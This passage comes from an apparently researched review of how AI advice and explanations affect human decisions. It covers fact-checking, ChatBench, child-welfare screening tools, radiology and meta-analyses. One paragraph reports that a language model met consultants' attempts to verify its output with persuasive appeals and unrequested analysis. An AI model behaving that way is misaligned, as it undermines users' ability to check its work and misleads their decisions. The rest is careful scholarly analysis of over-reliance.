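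Decisions were judged correct or incorrect against the opinion of four experts, so a "wrong" rejection is one they disagreed with. Nobody knows which projects would have succeeded. There were also only 48 submissions. Each received about 60 decisions, but the AI can have mistakenly rejected only some of the 48, so a few unusual submissions could have strongly influenced the results.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports similar results from an experiment that varied how persuasive the narratives were. The narratives somewhat increased people's reliance on the AI's predictions, but they did not substantially change decision accuracy at any level of persuasiveness, compared with the predictions alone. Some early evidence suggested that the more persuasive narratives made decisions worse.

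Rationales can help, as they did with the logic questions in Cohen and colleagues' study. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, but cannot tell from a submission whether the project will succeed. Fluent text may also take longer to check than to read. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which examining the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the task unaided, and people accepted the AI's answer.

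### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A designer could avoid some of this persuasion by showing what the AI found but not what it concluded. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowd workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. More careful raters had already labelled these sentences. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgement. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common judgement, and took the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

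The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, so dividing up the work achieved complementary performance without showing anyone the AI's advice.

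Jain and colleagues then tested nine versions of assistance against no assistance, with about 72 workers in each group. The table shows how often individual workers were right on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What workers saw | AI's judgement right | AI's judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgement | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
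| The same, with confidence | 84% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Only the version limited to search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from a reported 69.3% without assistance to 73.3% (p = 0.023). The two unassisted figures in the table imply an average nearer 67%, so the gain may have been larger. The fuller versions helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments as a debate had no detectable effect in either situation.

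Showing the AI's judgement with a confidence score but no reasoning also increased errors when the AI was wrong (p = 0.042). Showing the judgement alone did not increase them significantly (p > 0.054), but one result falling below the usual 5% threshold and the other above it doesn't establish that the confidence score made the difference.

Jain and colleagues counted over-reliance only where assisted workers did worse than unassisted ones, which avoids blaming the AI for errors people would have made anyway. They acknowledge that text creates another problem, because the AI can find accurate quotations and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Sorting cases by whether the AI's final judgement was right therefore doesn't separate helpful material from misleading material.

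One significant gain among nine versions could also be luck. In a follow-up, 264 workers saw the search results and quotations, and combining their majority vote with the AI's judgements gave an accuracy of 91.3%. The researchers compared this with the 89.3% from the first round, but the workers came from the same pool and were improving with practice. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time, and combining unassisted workers' answers with the AI's judgements gave 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with judgements and confidence significantly reduced accuracy (p = 0.004). So the evidence that the AI's judgements can mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them.

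People and AI are combined because they make different mistakes, and assistance may also reduce that difference. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors were more like the model's when people had assistance. The methods it tested for combining human and model judgements also could not reliably identify when to prefer the human's.

### A model's score and its users' score

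Developers usually test a language model by having it answer a set of questions alone. ChatBench, published by Chang and colleagues in 2025, gives such questions to people who can use the model. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed part of its data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers in which the AI clearly recommended one option.

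| Model | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

People working alone averaged 61.2%, so both models helped greatly. But GPT-4o's users scored lower than GPT-4o did alone, while Llama's users roughly matched Llama. The models' own scores differed by 9.7 points, but their users' scores differed by only 5.6.

That comparison slightly overstates how much of GPT-4o's advantage its users lost. The improvement over working alone was 8.1 points larger with GPT-4o, which implies that its users had started about 2.5 points behind. On these questions, a model's score predicted well which model would help people more, but not whether people using a model would score as well as the model did alone.

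Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between each person's answer and the AI's, using the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real users, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that Llama's users did better than the rule because they could read and judge its reasoning. This is plausible, but people saw the answer and the reasoning together, so testing it would require another group that saw only Llama's answer.

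### Counting the same evidence twice

Kong and colleagues' paper is mainly about correlation neglect, which means treating two overlapping sources of evidence as independent. Sky News Arabia, reporting MIT's announcement of the research on 30 November 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist who reaches a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

The fraud example from the decision-theory section shows how this can change a decision. In that example, 20 of the 100 orders are fraudulent, including 15 of the 25 sent to a new address. A new address raises the odds of fraud sixfold, from 1:4 (20%) to 3:2 (60%). Suppose the analyst has already noticed the address and then reads the rationale "new shipping address". If she treats the rationale as further evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 9:1 (90%).

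She should decline the order at either figure. But then she learns that the customer has reported a move, which should reduce the probability of fraud from 60% to 10%. Because she starts from 90%, it falls only to 40%. That is above the merchant's 25% threshold, so an explanation that would be worthless to an ideal agent has led her to decline an order she should approve.

Kong and colleagues represent evidence as separate cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, and trust, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. (Trust here is a pattern in decisions, not the attitude that questionnaires measure.) If she ignores the overlap completely, the AI makes her less accurate when two conditions hold:

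λ > 1 − β/2

AI's evidence / person's evidence < (β + 2λ − 2) / β

If she gives the AI's evidence full weight and the overlap is 90%, the AI does harm when it has less than 80% as much evidence as she does. If she gives its evidence half weight, the limit falls to 60%, so discounting the AI partly protects her. The average loss in this model is small. By its formulas, someone who would be right 76% of the time alone, and who gives the AI full weight, never loses more than about 1.3 percentage points. An earlier theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), finds a similar loss when people estimate a number, but no loss when there is no overlap.

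Kong and colleagues reject the possibility that people in the ChatBench data ignored overlap completely, though they can't estimate precisely how well people allowed for it. They estimate overlaps of only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little to double-count. The clearest finding is that people gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the ideal weight under their statistical model. This is hard to call an error, because the ideal weight depends on each language model's accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at the same question, and users saw only one response. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, users lacked the information to find the best decision.

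Users may be more likely to count the same evidence twice when they tell the AI their reasons and it repeats them in better prose. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same documents and randomly assigning each participant an AI that has read either those documents or different ones of equal value. They would need to measure participants' confidence as well as their accuracy, because repeated evidence can raise confidence without changing the answer.

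### When users can question the AI

Asking a language model for reasons may not help people detect its errors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study in which management consultants used a language model for strategic business decisions. When they tried to check its output, it responded with persuasive appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes with large amounts of unrequested analysis. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of what appears to be the same study, told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 become more persuasive when challenged.

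The style of the conversation may also affect what people learn. In a study of news described by the MIT Media Lab, people did worse later without AI when the AI had immediately given them the answer or mainly presented facts to accept. This association may not be causal, because people who found the task difficult may have asked for direct answers more often. An experiment could randomly assign the style of response and then test everyone without AI, because the immediate score alone would not show any loss of skill.

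Conversations also make it harder to interpret a comparison with a group that sees only the AI's recommendation, because participants who can ask "why?" get more time with the case as well as more explanation. To help separate these effects, a third group could ask the AI for facts about the case but not for reasons. Researchers would need to keep the transcripts to tell whether a participant changed her mind because of an argument, a new fact or her own question.

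### Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how people respond to bad advice. They chose six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because their AI model almost always got them wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants could answer or decline to answer.

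In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The difference persisted when the researchers displayed the advice automatically. Across the groups without a financial incentive, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with it. In the one experiment that measured it, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

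In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. This made people with AI more accurate, but they still declined far less often than people without it. In the fourth experiment, people without AI who were paid this way answered 27% correctly and declined 41%, losing about half a cent per question. People with AI answered 16% correctly and declined 8%, losing about 6 cents per question. An accuracy score would treat a wrong answer and a sensible refusal the same, whereas this payment rule penalizes only the wrong answer. Fraud analysts can similarly escalate an order instead of deciding on it, and they escalated fewer orders when they saw the model's score.

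The experiments show how people behave when the AI is wrong, but not that participants judged its reliability badly. Marcoccia and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they argue that because the advice was usually wrong, deferring to it can't have been sensible delegation. Participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought the AI was more likely to be right than wrong, and people who had found AI reliable elsewhere could reasonably think so.

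They also do not estimate everyday accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. Several newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest ones.

The experiments measured people's accuracy only when the AI was nearly always wrong, and it was about 9%. If people were correct 90% of the time when the AI was right, they would score about 86% with an AI that was right on 95% of questions, compared with the 27.5% they scored alone. On the same assumption, access to the AI would improve their average accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 23% of questions.

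A benchmark can include extra cases that the AI gets wrong, as long as it reports results separately for right and wrong advice and weights them by the error rate in actual use. This assumes that people would respond to wrong advice the same way if errors were rare, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not test.

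## Observation of decision support in use

People who use an AI system at work may have done so for years, under managers who want them to follow its advice. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that isolated experiments miss the organisational pressure, short deadlines and scarce resources that shape such work. Records of real decisions reflect these conditions, but they seldom include two versions of an explanation to compare, and they often lack the outcomes that would show whether a decision was right.

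### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Some of the best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. Its models use hundreds of details from public records to estimate how likely each child is to enter foster care or a similar placement, or to be the subject of another report. Workers see the highest score for any child in the family. If the placement score is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

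Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had caused some inputs to be miscalculated, often by entering a zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. The rest gave workers false information about children at risk, a situation no researcher could ethically create.

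The tool changed which reports workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but among reports whose correct placement score was at least 18, the share rose from 58% to 71%. Workers also corrected for some errors in the displayed scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low, and about 30% of the rest. They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged reports.

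Workers could do this because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the family's correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether later recruits would do as well.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the score the model should have produced, which may itself have been wrong about the child. The researchers calculated the correct scores later, from records that could have changed since the call, for example if an investigator identified a different perpetrator. If new information raised the recalculated score, the worker would seem to have noticed an error that did not exist at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did, but their results combine the two.

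The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation could have helped or hurt. If the screen had listed "no previous reports" for a family with six, a worker might have spotted the fault, or she might have trusted the list and not opened the records. All the workers used the same screen, so the data can't show which outcome is more likely.

### Reliance after five years of use

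For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours at the same hotline observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They identified four influences on workers' reliance on the tool: what workers knew about the family that the model did not, what they believed about the model's abilities, pressure from the organisation, and the difference between what the model predicts and what workers have to decide. For instance, a family can have a high long-term risk but not need a visit today because an investigator has just been there. After five years of use, many workers still found the tool a source of tension.

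Such disagreement can be useful. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers' decisions at this hotline reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores. One worker said that a prison term from ten years earlier had nothing to do with the current report. A measure that treated the score as the correct answer would count her decision as under-reliance.

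The researchers watched call screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make only 14 decisions. They also asked workers to think aloud, which may have changed how the workers used the score, as it seems to have done in the food experiment.

There is even less evidence on how reliance changes over time. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, investigations of the highest-risk reports rose sharply in the month of the launch and stayed higher until the data end in December 2017. That is an average for the whole hotline, so some workers may have followed the tool more over time and others less. Neither study measured individual workers' reliance from month to month.

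### Giving screeners an explanation

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes work with screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar tool. In a trial session with scores but no explanations, screeners tended to ignore a score that contradicted their own judgement. They said they wanted to know how the model reached its scores, so the researchers designed several displays. One listed SHAP values, labelled as risk factors and protective factors because screeners already used those terms.

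Another display showed similar past cases. The screeners objected to it because they avoid basing decisions on cases that merely look alike, since doing so can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. In the food experiment, similar examples had helped people catch more of the AI's errors than ingredient lists did. So professionals may have good reasons not to use the kind of explanation that performs best in a laboratory.

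Thirteen screeners then reviewed seven past reports with the remaining displays. They called the SHAP list helpful in 91.8% of their reviews, and called no other display helpful in more than 20.5%. But they said the score had strongly affected their decision in only 15.6% of cases, compared with 46.4% among 12 data and social scientists who did the same task. Their most common reason for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view. Some items in the list puzzled them, such as missing birth dates for the parents, which appeared to lower a child's risk.

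These ratings do not show that the list improved decisions. The reports came from real calls, but the researchers paired them with artificial data to protect privacy, so the list could contradict the caller's account. The study also had no group that saw only the score, and no outcomes to check the decisions against.

### Unexplained advice in three hospital departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months observing radiologists at a large American hospital and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools that gave no reasons for their results. In each, radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the AI result, which usually differed from theirs.

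| Diagnosis | AI's output | Evidence for checking it | Usual response to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles on a CT scan | Hundreds of views, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Examined the area and often changed their opinion |
| Breast cancer | Shapes on a mammogram | Several images, earlier mammograms, medical history | Looked briefly and dismissed the AI's result |
| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their opinion |

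The breast radiologists had less than three minutes for each patient and often saw over 100 a day. After years of checking marks that they judged harmless, they were convinced that the tool was a waste of time. The lung radiologists at the same hospital had also used their tool for years, but had come to depend on it. When it failed one afternoon, one of them messaged and then phoned a technician, and put the case aside while she waited.

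These differences are consistent with the maze experiments, in which people checked the AI's answer when checking was easy and worthwhile. A circle on a lung scan shows a radiologist where to look, and she can examine the spot from several angles. She can't check an estimate of "11 years 8 months" this way, because the textbook has only one picture for each year of age. However, the departments also differed in their workload, the disease and the tool itself, so we can't tell from the study which of these mattered most.

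The hospital had not installed the software that could produce heatmaps for the bone-age tool. A heatmap might have shown the radiologists whether the tool's estimate depended on the wrist, which some of them considered less reliable than the fingers. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations may enable professionals to use an AI's advice but can't guarantee that they will, because reading explanations also takes time.

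The study doesn't show which department handled the advice best. The researchers had no long-term records of patients' health, so they could not tell whether the breast radiologists were avoiding false alarms or missing cancers.

### When the decision hides the outcome

In many fields, even complete records would not settle such a question, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose a strict judge decides whether to detain 1,000 defendants before trial. She releases 700, of whom 105 commit a crime while they wait, and detains 300. In hindsight, she was right to release 595 people. But the 300 in jail had no opportunity to offend, so nobody knows how many of them she was right to detain.

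If 180 of the people she detained would have offended, she made 595 + 180 = 775 correct decisions, an accuracy of 77.5%. If only 30 would have, her accuracy was 62.5%, and the people she detained were less likely to offend than those she released. The records would be the same in both cases, and for any accuracy from 59.5% to 89.5%. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because only some cases are labeled with their outcome.

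The Allegheny data have the same problem. After the launch, 21% of investigations led the county to offer the family services, up from 18%. This suggests that workers were choosing better which reports to investigate, but the figures cover only families that an investigator visited, so they can't show how many children in danger were in the reports workers didn't choose.

Randomly assigning cases to decision-makers can supply part of the missing information. Suppose a more lenient judge receives another 1,000 defendants, chosen at random from the same pool.

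| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Offended before trial | 105 | 165 |
| Detained | 300 | 100 |

If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 200 more, those 200 account for the 60 extra crimes. The strict judge's decision to detain was therefore correct for about 60 of these 200 people, and only the other 100 of her 300 detentions remain unknown. Her accuracy must be between 65.5% and 75.5%, a much narrower range. The calculation fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous, and not only about how many people to detain.

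Another solution is to use an outcome that is recorded regardless of the decision, such as hospital admissions. An organisation can also accept a few randomly chosen cases that it would normally reject. The merchant in the fraud experiments could approve a small random sample of suspicious orders and accept the losses in exchange for the information. But a child-protection agency could not ignore randomly chosen reports to get the same kind of information.

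### Randomised trials in courts and child protection

Researchers can also randomise the advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation for a randomly selected set of defendants and decided on the others without this advice. This design can show how the advice changed the judge's decisions, but not what any detained defendant would have done if released. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial also had only one judge.

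Grimon and Mills ran a larger trial with child-protection workers in Colorado, covering 4,681 cases. Teams of about five people discussed each report, and for a random selection of families they could also consult a risk score from 1 to 20. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. The researchers measured the results with hospital records, which also cover children whom nobody investigated. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose team had access to the score.

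The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of the healthier ones. They did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to facts it did not capture, such as recent changes in the family. A study that measured only how often workers agreed with the score would not have detected the benefit.

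Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the effect on injuries because, for legal and practical reasons, the study couldn't include a group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised supervisors' access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors with the score provided more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Unlike in Colorado, the benefit came with closer agreement between scores and decisions. Harm may not have fallen as much as reports did, though, because a report depends on somebody noticing the problem.

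All three trials varied access to the advice. No published field trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly varied the explanation while keeping the advice the same. There is therefore good evidence that a risk score can help child-protection workers, but no comparable evidence on whether adding an explanation to the score would help them more.

### Where field and laboratory evidence differ

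Both kinds of evidence indicate that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring decisions, and that people check advice more when checking is quick and useful. Both also indicate that decision support can work by directing attention to other information. A note about an apartment's odd combination of rooms did this in the laboratory, and a score alone seems to have done it in Colorado.

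Laboratory and field studies appear to conflict on over-reliance. Laboratory participants often accept wrong advice, whereas the Allegheny hotline workers corrected many wrong scores and the breast radiologists ignored most of the advice they received. Part of the difference is probably that the hotline workers could find the correct family history in another database, while laboratory participants usually have only the information on the screen. Professionals also have more freedom to ignore a tool they dislike, and participants in a short experiment don't have time to grow tired of false alarms.

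Neither experiments nor field studies can rank explanation methods on their own. Experiments can compare several methods on the same cases, but the ranking may depend on a participant's access to records, workload or experience with the tool. Field studies include those conditions, but so far they have either compared decisions made with and without a score or observed one system without changing it.

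A field trial of explanations would also have to be very large. If adding an explanation to the score reduced injuries by half as much as the score itself did, a trial like the one in Colorado would need about four times as many cases, or nearly 19,000, to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Each additional explanation method would need another group of families. An agency could test one or two methods this way, and would have to choose them using laboratory results from people who did not have the agency's records or share its habits.

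## Meta-analyses and the comparison of methods across domains

An agency choosing one or two explanation methods for a field trial will want to know which have worked best elsewhere. Single experiments rarely show this, because most are small and their results conflict. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect, which is usually more precise than the estimate from any one of them. But the average depends on which experiments researchers happened to run, so it is hard to use for ranking methods.

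### What explanations add to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how often people chose the right answer in a classification task, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a borrower will repay. Haag left out experiments in which people only predicted the model's output, and experiments that gave the same person several kinds of support, as the fraud experiments did.

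The tasks differed in difficulty and length, so Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

Standardised mean difference = (average score with the explanation − average score without it) / standard deviation of individual scores

Suppose people with AI-only support get 74% of cases right on average, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. An explanation that raises the average to 75% has a standardised effect of 1/11, or 0.09. (Haag uses Hedges' g, a version with a small correction for small samples.)

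| Comparison | Participants | Standardised effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation against AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a random person given AI advice with explanations would outscore a random person working alone about 64% of the time. They would outscore a random person given AI advice without explanations about 52.5% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations. The two comparisons draw on different sets of experiments, though, so subtracting the smaller effect size (0.09) from the larger (0.52) would not give the exact effect of the advice.

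Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which covers faults such as unclear randomisation or the removal of participants after assignment. He rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. The effect of adding an explanation to the advice differed significantly between the three groups:

| Risk of bias | Effect over AI-only support | 95% interval |
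|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Haag gives a p-value of 0.02 for the middle row, which can't be right if the interval includes zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The high-risk studies may have used tasks that suit explanations better, so their faults may not account for the whole difference.

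Haag then compared three types of explanation with AI-only support. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), similar examples 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attribution differs significantly from zero, but the three effects do not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49).

Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the data are too imprecise to show this. By a rough calculation from his intervals, the true difference between feature attribution and similar examples could be from about −0.2 to 0.25. Either extreme would be more than twice the size of the average effect of adding an explanation. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form fits the task, an idea known as cognitive fit theory. That would be consistent with Cohen and colleagues' results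 on puzzles and logic questions, but Haag did not classify the tasks in a way that could test the theory.

### How much the effects vary

Heterogeneity is variation in the true effect across experiments. Researchers usually report it as I², the estimated percentage of the variation in results that sampling error does not explain. Haag found an I² of 86% when comparing explained advice with no support, and 50% when comparing it with AI-only support.

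The standard deviation of the true effects is easier to interpret than I² because it measures directly how much those effects vary. I² also depends on sample size. If every experiment doubled in size, sampling error would shrink and I² would rise, although the true effects had not changed. Haag's interval and I² imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 for the comparison with AI-only support. With an average effect of 0.09, explanations would then make people less accurate in about a third of settings, and effects between −0.3 and 0.5 would not be unusual.

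Much of this variation comes from five extreme results. When Haag removed them, the average hardly changed (0.10), but I² fell to 15%. That implies a standard deviation across settings of just under 0.1, so explanations would do harm in about one setting in seven. But removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and those five may come from the settings where explanations matter most.

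The 68 estimates in this comparison also overlap, since an experiment with three explanation groups supplies three estimates that share the same task, AI and control group. Haag divided the control group between them to avoid counting its members more than once, but his model otherwise seems to treat the estimates as independent. If so, the interval around 0.09 is probably somewhat too narrow.

### People with AI against the better of the two

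*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests for complementary performance, which it calls synergy, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Later papers sometimes confuse these numbers. Guo and colleagues, for instance, describe the work as a meta-analysis of "370 studies". An experiment with three versions of the screen and two measures of performance can supply six effect sizes, so 370 effect sizes are much weaker evidence than 370 separate experiments would be.

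People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI:

| Results included | Effect against the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
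| People better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as fraud analysts do. In a creation task, they produce open-ended work, such as text or images. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks. Their average is not significantly above zero, but it is significantly higher than the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI both made the whole decision.

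Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between results with explanations and results without them. They infer that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. Their evidence on the effect of explanations is weaker than Haag's, because Haag compared groups within the same experiment, while they mostly compared different experiments, which may differ in many other ways.

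Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found a possible reason for the lack of difference. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With explanations and this feedback, the effect relative to the better of the person or AI alone was 0.30 (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48); with explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn which explanations accompany good advice.

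This idea is worth testing in an experiment, but the reanalysis can't confirm it. None of the papers randomly varied feedback, and only 24 effect sizes combined it with explanations. Experiments with feedback may also have differed in other ways. For example, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback but matched the AI's accuracy to people's, and their participants outperformed the AI even without explanations. An experiment like theirs raises the average for explanations with feedback, even though the explanations added nothing. Berger and colleagues did control for Vaccaro and colleagues' other variables one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same.

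### Opposite effects within one experiment

An average near zero can also hide opposite effects, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Some also saw which features had influenced the AI's recommendation. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first answer to follow wrong advice, and how often they corrected a wrong first answer by following correct advice.

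The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. By itself, perceived transparency was associated with fewer switches to wrong advice. But people who found the AI transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues did not find comparable effects on switches to right advice.

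The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the attitudes. People inclined to trust computers may both rate an AI as competent and follow its mistakes, whatever the screen shows. The estimates for the separate paths are therefore less certain than the estimate of the explanation's overall effect. If the paths are real, the balance between them could easily differ from one task to another, which would produce the kind of heterogeneity that Haag found.

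### Why domains are hard to compare

Heatmaps helped Senoner and colleagues' factory workers, while SHAP lists did not measurably help Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud analysts. This doesn't show that heatmaps are better than SHAP lists, because the two experiments also differed in the model's accuracy, the interface, the participants and the room for improvement. For example, the factory's AI was right on nearly every board, so workers could gain just by following it more often, whereas the fraud analysts reviewed the orders the merchant's model was least certain about.

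Statisticians call this confounding. The method changes together with the setting, and the data can't show which of them caused the difference in results.

Confounding can produce a false ranking of explanation methods even when every experiment is sound. Suppose any explanation has an effect of 0.3 when people can easily check the advice and no effect when they can't. Researchers test heatmaps in four experiments with easy checks and one without, and counterfactuals in one with easy checks and four without. Heatmaps then average 0.24 and counterfactuals 0.06, although the two work equally well in every setting. More experiments with the same pattern would make the false difference look more certain. Haag's comparison of explanation types has no protection against this.

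Results can change greatly between tasks even when researchers keep most of the setting the same. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used one interface, one pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on every task. Two of the tasks gave opposite results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
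| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Whatever the reason, the same explanation would have accompanied a success if tested only on birds and a failure if tested only on hotel reviews.

The ranking of methods can also change from one task to another. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues (not their SimEval study) that used census records in one task and short biographies in another. Showing similar examples gave the best results in both. Highlighting features came second on the biographies, ahead of the control condition, but last on the census records. Tests without people have the same problem. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) concludes that a method's suitability depends strongly on the type of data.

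Standardised effects depend partly on the length of the experiment, because the standard deviation does. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each person judges 20 cases, chance raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 11 points. If each judges 100, it is 6.6 points. The same one-point gain in accuracy is then a standardised effect of 0.09 in the shorter experiment and 0.15 in the longer one. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their studies measured accuracy on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500, and that their weights do not account for this.

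### Dividing the gain by the room for improvement

Guo, Wu and colleagues propose a different unit, based on how much an ideal decision-maker could gain in each task:

Normalised gain = (average score with the explanation − average score without it) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

An explanation that raises accuracy by 3 points achieves 25% of the possible improvement if the benchmark is 12 points above the baseline, and 100% if the benchmark is 3 points above it.

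Dividing each method's gain by the available gain can change the order of the methods across tasks, but not within one task, where every gain is divided by the same number. For example, if researchers test two explanation methods on fraud detection, where the available gain is 12 points, and on X-rays, where it is 3 points, they divide the gains by 12 on the first task and by 3 on the second.

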